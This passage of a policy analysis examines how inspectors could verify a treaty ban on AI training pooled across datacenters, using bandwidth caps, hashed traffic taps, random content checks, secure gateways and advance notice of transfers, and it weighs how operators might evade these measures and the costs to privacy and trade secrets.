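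An agreement could instead cap the data rate of the link between sites. Slowing 4-bit DiLoCo with 500 steps by a factor of 100 would require a cap of about 8 Mb/s. At that rate, copying the trillion-parameter model to another site would take 23 days, and one nightly backup of 100 TB would take more than three years. The cap would stop pooled training about as effectively as cutting the fiber, but it would also stop most commercial traffic.

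### What counts as pooled training

A rule also has to define what it bars. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning. Further training of models that existed before the treaty has a lower cap, 10²³ operations. These definitions apply to training anywhere, so an inspector does not have to show that a particular transfer was illegal. Traffic on a link would just be evidence that two sites had contributed to the same run.

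The draft's definition does not settle whether computation counts towards the cap at a site that only generates samples for reinforcement learning and does not change any parameters. If the rule leaves out sampling, which can take most of the computation, an operator can use most of its chips at other sites without the rule treating this as pooling. If the rule includes sampling, an operator that saves ordinary customers' conversations and later trains on them may have retroactively broken it.

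Suppose one site trains a model and sends the weights to another, which fine-tunes it on its own data. The sites have worked on the same model, but one after the other and with a single transfer. Suppose instead that both sites start from the same weights, train separately for a month, and average the results once at the end. This also takes very little traffic, but the chips at both sites have worked on one model at the same time. A rule that defines pooled training by repeated exchanges would miss the second case. A rule that bars any transfer of weights for further training would cover it, but would also bar the handover in the first.

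Operators can also fine-tune a model by changing only a small fraction of its weights. If they change 1 percent, an uncompressed update of the trillion-parameter model shrinks from 2 TB to 20 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that bandwidth limits may not work against such methods.

Whether a copy of finished weights is legal would depend on what the receiving site does with it. A site could receive a model to serve to customers and later start training it without any further traffic on the link, so an inspector would need to know what the site's chips were doing.

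The draft treaty's definition of a chip cluster has a similar problem. The draft requires clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in declared facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gb/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". An inspector can measure the bandwidth, but an operator can train a model with less than 25 Gb/s. Rahman concludes from his simulations that clusters within the size limit could, in a relatively short time, train models larger than the draft permits. The third criterion would cover these clusters, but it depends on their purpose, which metadata cannot establish.

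Definitions and limits would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues let the technical body change them, and their draft restricts research into distributed training methods that would allow training outside monitored facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more pessimistic view from Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of the infrastructure. The limits on pods suggest that less control might be enough, but they still require control inside every large datacenter.

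### Who has to prove what

Because metadata leave so many cases unresolved, the burden of proof could decide most disputes. If the inspector has to prove a violation, the alarms in the calculation above are too unreliable to do so. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, an alarm is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. An operator could offer an innocent explanation, and the inspector would have to drop the case or find other evidence.

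The draft by Scher and colleagues puts much of the burden on the operator. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance about how chips are used, the chips must be powered off. The draft also presumes that unauthorized development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors therefore do not have to prove intent, but they still have to show that the development took place.

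The same principle would require an operator to disconnect a link unless it could show that the link carried no pooled training. An honest operator could not show this from metadata if, for example, its sites stored each other's checkpoints, because that traffic looks much like DiLoCo traffic. An inspector who applied the principle strictly would have to order operators to disconnect many lawful links.

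A compromise would be to put the burden of proof on the operator only after an alarm. The operator could keep the link open if it satisfactorily explained the traffic within a few days. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about ten operators a day would have to explain permitted traffic, so the evidence would have to be easy to produce. Operators would also need records made at the time of the transfer, such as the signed hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal later changes) proposed in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, because an explanation written after an alarm proves little.

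## Rules that add declarations and checks of content

An inspector who has only metadata must guess the purpose of a transfer from its pattern. An agreement could instead require the operator to state the purpose of every large transfer and let the inspector check some of these statements against the data. The inspector could then clear a backup that looks like DiLoCo traffic by examining its contents.

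Most of the published designs come from Naci Cankaya, who wrote the study of network taps published under the name nacicankaya and the working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that would record the traffic.

### From declaration to check

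Suppose site A sends site B a 6 TB checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model every hour. The operator declares each transfer's endpoints, size, time and purpose.

A tap at the edge of the site divides the passing data into pieces and calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash is 32 bytes, however large the piece. The inspector receives only the hashes and, in nacicankaya's version, the packet headers and times. With one hash per megabyte, a 6 TB checkpoint produces about 190 MB of hashes. The operator keeps the data, or whatever it needs to rebuild the data exactly.

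Weeks later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. *A system overview* places this check in an isolated room inside the operator's datacenter, so that no confidential data leave the site. The operator, the inspector and a third party each supply a computer for the room. All three receive the same data, recalculate the hashes, and compare the contents with the declaration. They release a result only if they agree, and by default the result shows only which hashes passed.

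The check can fail in several ways:

- If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the operator has failed outright.
- If the data match the hash but not the declared activity, the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty, so the inspector investigates.
- If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the room, and the disagreement itself has to be investigated.

Technical errors will therefore still cause false alarms. *A system overview* calls for tests to find their usual causes and for an agreed procedure for deciding whether an alarm came from error or malice. It leaves the details of that procedure open.

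The inspector needs surprisingly few checks. If a fraction p of the data violates the rule and each check recognises a violation, n random checks find at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, 300 random checks give a 95 percent chance of detection. For a given p, the number of checks needed does not depend on how much data the link carries. If 4-bit DiLoCo adds 0.8 Gb/s to a link that averages 100 Gb/s, metadata might never reveal the addition, but 375 random checks would find it with 95 percent probability. Over a 100-day run, that is fewer than four checks a day.

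Metadata can reduce the number of checks further. If the inspector first checks transfers with repeated sizes and regular timing, and a fifth of those are training traffic, 14 checks are enough. Some checks should stay random, because an operator that knows the selection criteria can avoid matching them.

### What the contents reveal

None of the designs specifies tests for traffic between datacenters, but some are easy to imagine. The computers in the protected room could hash a copy of finished weights and compare the result with the hash of a registered model. They could open a backup and compare its files with the originals. To check a gradient, they could try to recalculate it from the declared model and training data.

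Checkpoints that two sites store for each other are harder to check, because the weights in them look the same whether or not the receiving site uses them in training. The inspector can instead replay an hour of site A's training, starting from its 1 o'clock checkpoint and using only its own data. The result should match site A's 2 o'clock checkpoint if the site trains alone, and will differ if the sites are secretly averaging their weights.

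With 500 ten-second steps between synchronizations, about 72 percent of hourly intervals contain a synchronization, so replaying a few intervals should be enough. But a test cluster with 1 percent of the site's chips would need about 100 hours to replay an hour of training. Any discrepancy in the result also has to be distinguishable from small rounding differences between machines. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake training records that pass a partial replay, and that countering this requires further tests.

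Some contents will remain unreadable. A customer may encrypt its files before storing them, so even the operator sees only random-looking bytes. A compressed and encrypted model update would look the same. The inspector could limit how much unreadable data may cross a link, or ask the customer to confirm the backup, but cannot tell from the hash alone what the data contains.

### Two studies of feasibility

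According to an estimate by nacicankaya, taps at a datacenter's edge would cost less than 0.01 percent of the datacenter's price. The estimate starts with a group of 256 GPUs whose answers to customers take up a little under 1 Gb/s. At that rate, a datacenter with 200,000 GPUs sends about 600 Gb/s. To allow for other traffic, nacicankaya multiplies this by 100, which gives 60 Tb/s. About 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers could process that much for $885,000. The datacenter used for comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, cost about $9.3 billion.

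These are material costs only and leave out the guards, cameras and enclosures needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the tap. The factor of 100 is also a guess, because nacicankaya had no data on what crosses the edge of an AI datacenter.

Cankaya and colleagues give a more detailed design for the recording device, which they call a "Secure Gateway Device." It sits where traffic enters the datacenter, just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption. It hashes packet contents and rewrites the header fields that a sender can choose freely, because an operator could hide messages there. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal through their timing. Both parties jointly generate the random numbers for the new headers, so neither can use them to send messages.

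The study focuses on customers' requests to language models, although its definition of outside traffic includes links to the operator's other sites. It assumes that physical monitoring rules out every other way of communicating with the chips, and that the operator stores everything the device hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs producing 2 × 10⁸ tokens per second would require 1,260 petabytes of storage per year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They consider this a pessimistic upper bound because the calculation includes about 200 bytes of packaging per token.

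The largest remaining gap is in the models' answers. Language models choose words partly at random, and replaying a computation does not always give exactly the same result, so an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could send out about 40 Mb/s this way, which would move a 27 GB sparse update of the trillion-parameter model in 90 minutes. Reaching that rate requires every GPU to run inference, which leaves none for training, so this method is a greater risk for model theft than for pooled training.

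Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues have a software simulation that processes about 39 Mb/s, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed of a 400 Gb/s link. They expect a small team of engineers to take a few months to build a demonstration, and note that others have already built the main components separately.

### Keys that the operator can and cannot disclose

If a tap records encrypted data, the inspector needs the key as well as the original. Programs and gateways usually agree on a new key for each session and discard it afterwards. The operator's machines hold these session keys, so the operator can store them and hand them over in the protected room after the session ends, when they can decrypt only old traffic. Cankaya and colleagues note that an operator could hide messages in its choice of keys, and suggest generating the keys jointly, like the random numbers for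 headers.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that protects data even from the machine's owner. If it creates the key and deletes it after use, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover the key, and the recorded traffic stays unreadable. For the inspector to read the traffic, the operator would have to leave it unencrypted on the tapped link or let the inspector install a device that decrypts and re-encrypts it on the way.

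This is mostly a problem for the future. According to nacicankaya, Nvidia is moving towards such protection throughout its systems, but low-overhead encryption of traffic between its machines probably won't arrive until its Rubin generation of chips or later. Google's and Amazon's AI chips do not encrypt chip-to-chip connections.

Operators can avoid both problems on an interconnect by giving the inspector a tap on the inner side of the link's encryption. This is harder when the router does the encrypting, as with MACsec on Meta's connections between regions, because the cable on the link side of the router then carries only encrypted data. The operator would have to put the tap between the router and the cluster or record the router's keys.

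### Applying this to links between datacenters

*A system overview* treats training as harder to monitor than inference. For inference, inspectors can draw a boundary around a few hundred chips and tap only the small volume of requests and answers that crosses it. For training, the boundary has to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps have to handle all-reduce and checkpoint traffic. If training were pooled across two sites, the boundary would have to enclose both sites and the fiber between them.

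The inspector may not have to guard the whole length of a fiber from Atlanta to Wisconsin, which nobody could do, because taps inside both buildings record everything that enters or leaves. If a hidden third site feeds data into the cable, the receiving end will have hashes that the sending end lacks. A hidden site could still copy passing data without changing the hashes, but it would receive only data that the operator must be able to explain.

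Bandwidth is the bigger difficulty. The equipment costs about $5,900 per 400 Gb/s by nacicankaya's estimate, which is trivial for a single link of that size. But the 60 Tb/s in the estimate is little more than one fiber pair carries on Meta's AI Backbone. At the same price, tapping the 16 to 48 petabits per second planned between regions of Meta's Prometheus cluster would cost $240 to $710 million at each end.

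Storage could become impossible before the taps became unaffordable. A full 400 Gb/s link carries 4,320 TB per day in each direction, and a 16 Pb/s connection carries 40,000 times as much. The operator already has the originals of backups, weights and datasets, and only needs to be able to rebuild the same bytes, but it would normally discard gradients and attention caches after use. Under a ban on pooled training, the bulk copies that operators most want to keep making would therefore need the least extra storage, as long as operators do not overwrite old versions too soon.

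For the fastest connections, nacicankaya proposes random sampling. A splitter on every fiber would feed an optical switch, which would connect one fiber at a time to a recorder. The operator could not predict which fiber would be recorded. Sampling 0.01 percent of the traffic between groups of 256 GPUs would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2 percent of the group's price. The recorder could keep the sampled data itself, so the operator would not have to store all the traffic.

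Even such a sparse sample would contain about 200 MB of a 2 TB DiLoCo exchange, if the switch changed fibers often enough. Each piece of a gradient is practically unique, so it can be matched to one step of one training run. The operator would label the data with the job, layer and step to make the match feasible. The design was meant for the network inside a datacenter. nacicankaya is also unsure whether the recorder would receive enough light at the highest speeds without amplification.

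### Separate fibers, gateways and advance notice

An agreement could adopt simpler measures first, or use them to reduce the amount of content that inspectors need to check.

**Separate fibers.** The operator could put customers' requests on one fiber and storage traffic on another. According to nacicankaya, physical separation makes monitoring easier because there are fewer paths to cover and the position of a cable is better evidence than an address in a packet header. Metadata would also become more informative, since a 2 TB transfer that looks normal on a mixed link would stand out on one that should carry only text.

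The storage fiber would remain a problem, since Covenant-72B and Composer 2 both exchanged model updates through storage. Inspectors would have to check which machines can reach that fiber. Separation also wastes capacity, because one fiber may be idle while the other is full. Google is merging its two wide-area networks, so it would have to reverse some of that work.

**Approved gateways.** The trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for checking model weights could also act as a gateway between datacenters, comparing each model copy sent through it with a list of finished models. At 400 Gb/s, reading the trillion-parameter model would take 40 seconds, a negligible delay for a new release. Scher and Thiergart note that joint monitoring of traffic in and out of datacenters could also reduce the risk of someone moving weights improperly, which gives operators their own reason to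 accept it.

If all large transfers went through the gateway, a simple volume alarm could cover the rest of the link. The gateway's log would show how often each site receives new weights. A new version every 22 minutes would suggest reinforcement learning with remote sampling, even if each copy were acceptable on its own. But the gateway would need a rule for small updates and newly fine-tuned models, and it could not detect whether the receiving site trained the model further.

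**Advance notice.** The operator could announce bulk copies a day ahead, with their size, direction and time. Companies that schedule these transfers would already have most of this information. The inspector could compare the announcements with the recorded volumes without seeing any content, and then look for training in the unannounced traffic.

Announcements could make detection much faster. In the earlier example, an inspector needed 900 hourly readings to notice the extra volume from training. If announcements account for enough of the traffic to make the unexplained fluctuation ten times smaller, nine readings are enough.

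An operator could respond by hiding training traffic inside an announced transfer. A 500 GB DiLoCo update would add only 0.5 percent to a nightly backup of 100 TB, although the operator would then have to wait a day between synchronizations. Advance notice therefore works best with occasional content checks. Announcements are also written statements, and disproving one later gives the inspector stronger evidence than a classifier alarm does.

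Advance notice is the easiest of these measures to try because it requires no changes to the network. Hourly volumes and a list of planned copies would be enough to find out how much of a link's traffic the operator can explain.

### Secrets, privacy and the inspector's equipment

Companies would object that the records expose trade secrets. An inspector cannot reverse a hash, but can guess the data and check whether the hash matches. If each hash covered one token in a standard message, the inspector would need to try only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing about 100 network frames together. Large files are much harder to guess, but an inspector who already has a copy of one could learn from a matching hash that the operator has it too.

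The declarations themselves can reveal information, since a list of checkpoint copies shows how many models a company is training and roughly how large they are. The hash cannot hide this, so the agreement would have to limit who sees the declarations, or allow broad labels such as "file transfer", with the details disclosed only in the protected room.

Customer privacy is harder to reconcile with checks of content. Some providers promise to delete conversations immediately, but an operator that has to produce the originals on request must keep them. That archive would be a target for hackers and court orders even if inspectors never opened it. In nacicankaya's view, the operator could feasibly store such data indefinitely, but the legal position would vary from case to case. On an interconnect, the rule could exempt small messages and require originals only for bulk transfers. An operator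 could then try to evade the rule by splitting updates into small messages, so the exemption would need a limit on total volume, which the inspector can monitor from metadata.

The inspector's equipment is also a security risk. Baker and colleagues warn that taps could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest using simple, open designs that all parties have examined, scanning every device, and dismantling a random sample. They also suggest physically limiting what the devices can send and, as in nuclear arms control, escorting visiting inspectors.

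Cankaya and colleagues add a check that does not require trust in the inspector's chips. A splitter on the tap's outgoing fiber gives the operator a copy of every bit sent to the inspector. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own data to see whether anything else is leaving. It also re-sends the signal through its own equipment to remove messages hidden in the timing or the light. The inspector uses another splitter to confirm that the hashes arrive unchanged.

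The protected room is more sensitive than the taps because the inspector's computers there handle actual weights and customer data. *A system overview* notes that a malicious computer could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, so the parties would have to agree on a maximum number of faults. It recommends much stricter shielding for this room than for the rest of the datacenter. Such shielding is more practical there because the room may need to hold only three racks.

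Taps can also disrupt the network. A device that receives and re-sends traffic cuts the link if it fails, and nacicankaya estimates that 256 GPUs serving customers can earn about $100,000 a day. A passive splitter has no electronics to fail, but it diverts 5 to 10 percent of the light. Citing measurements from Meta's network, nacicankaya expects this loss to cause more connections to fail across a large fleet.
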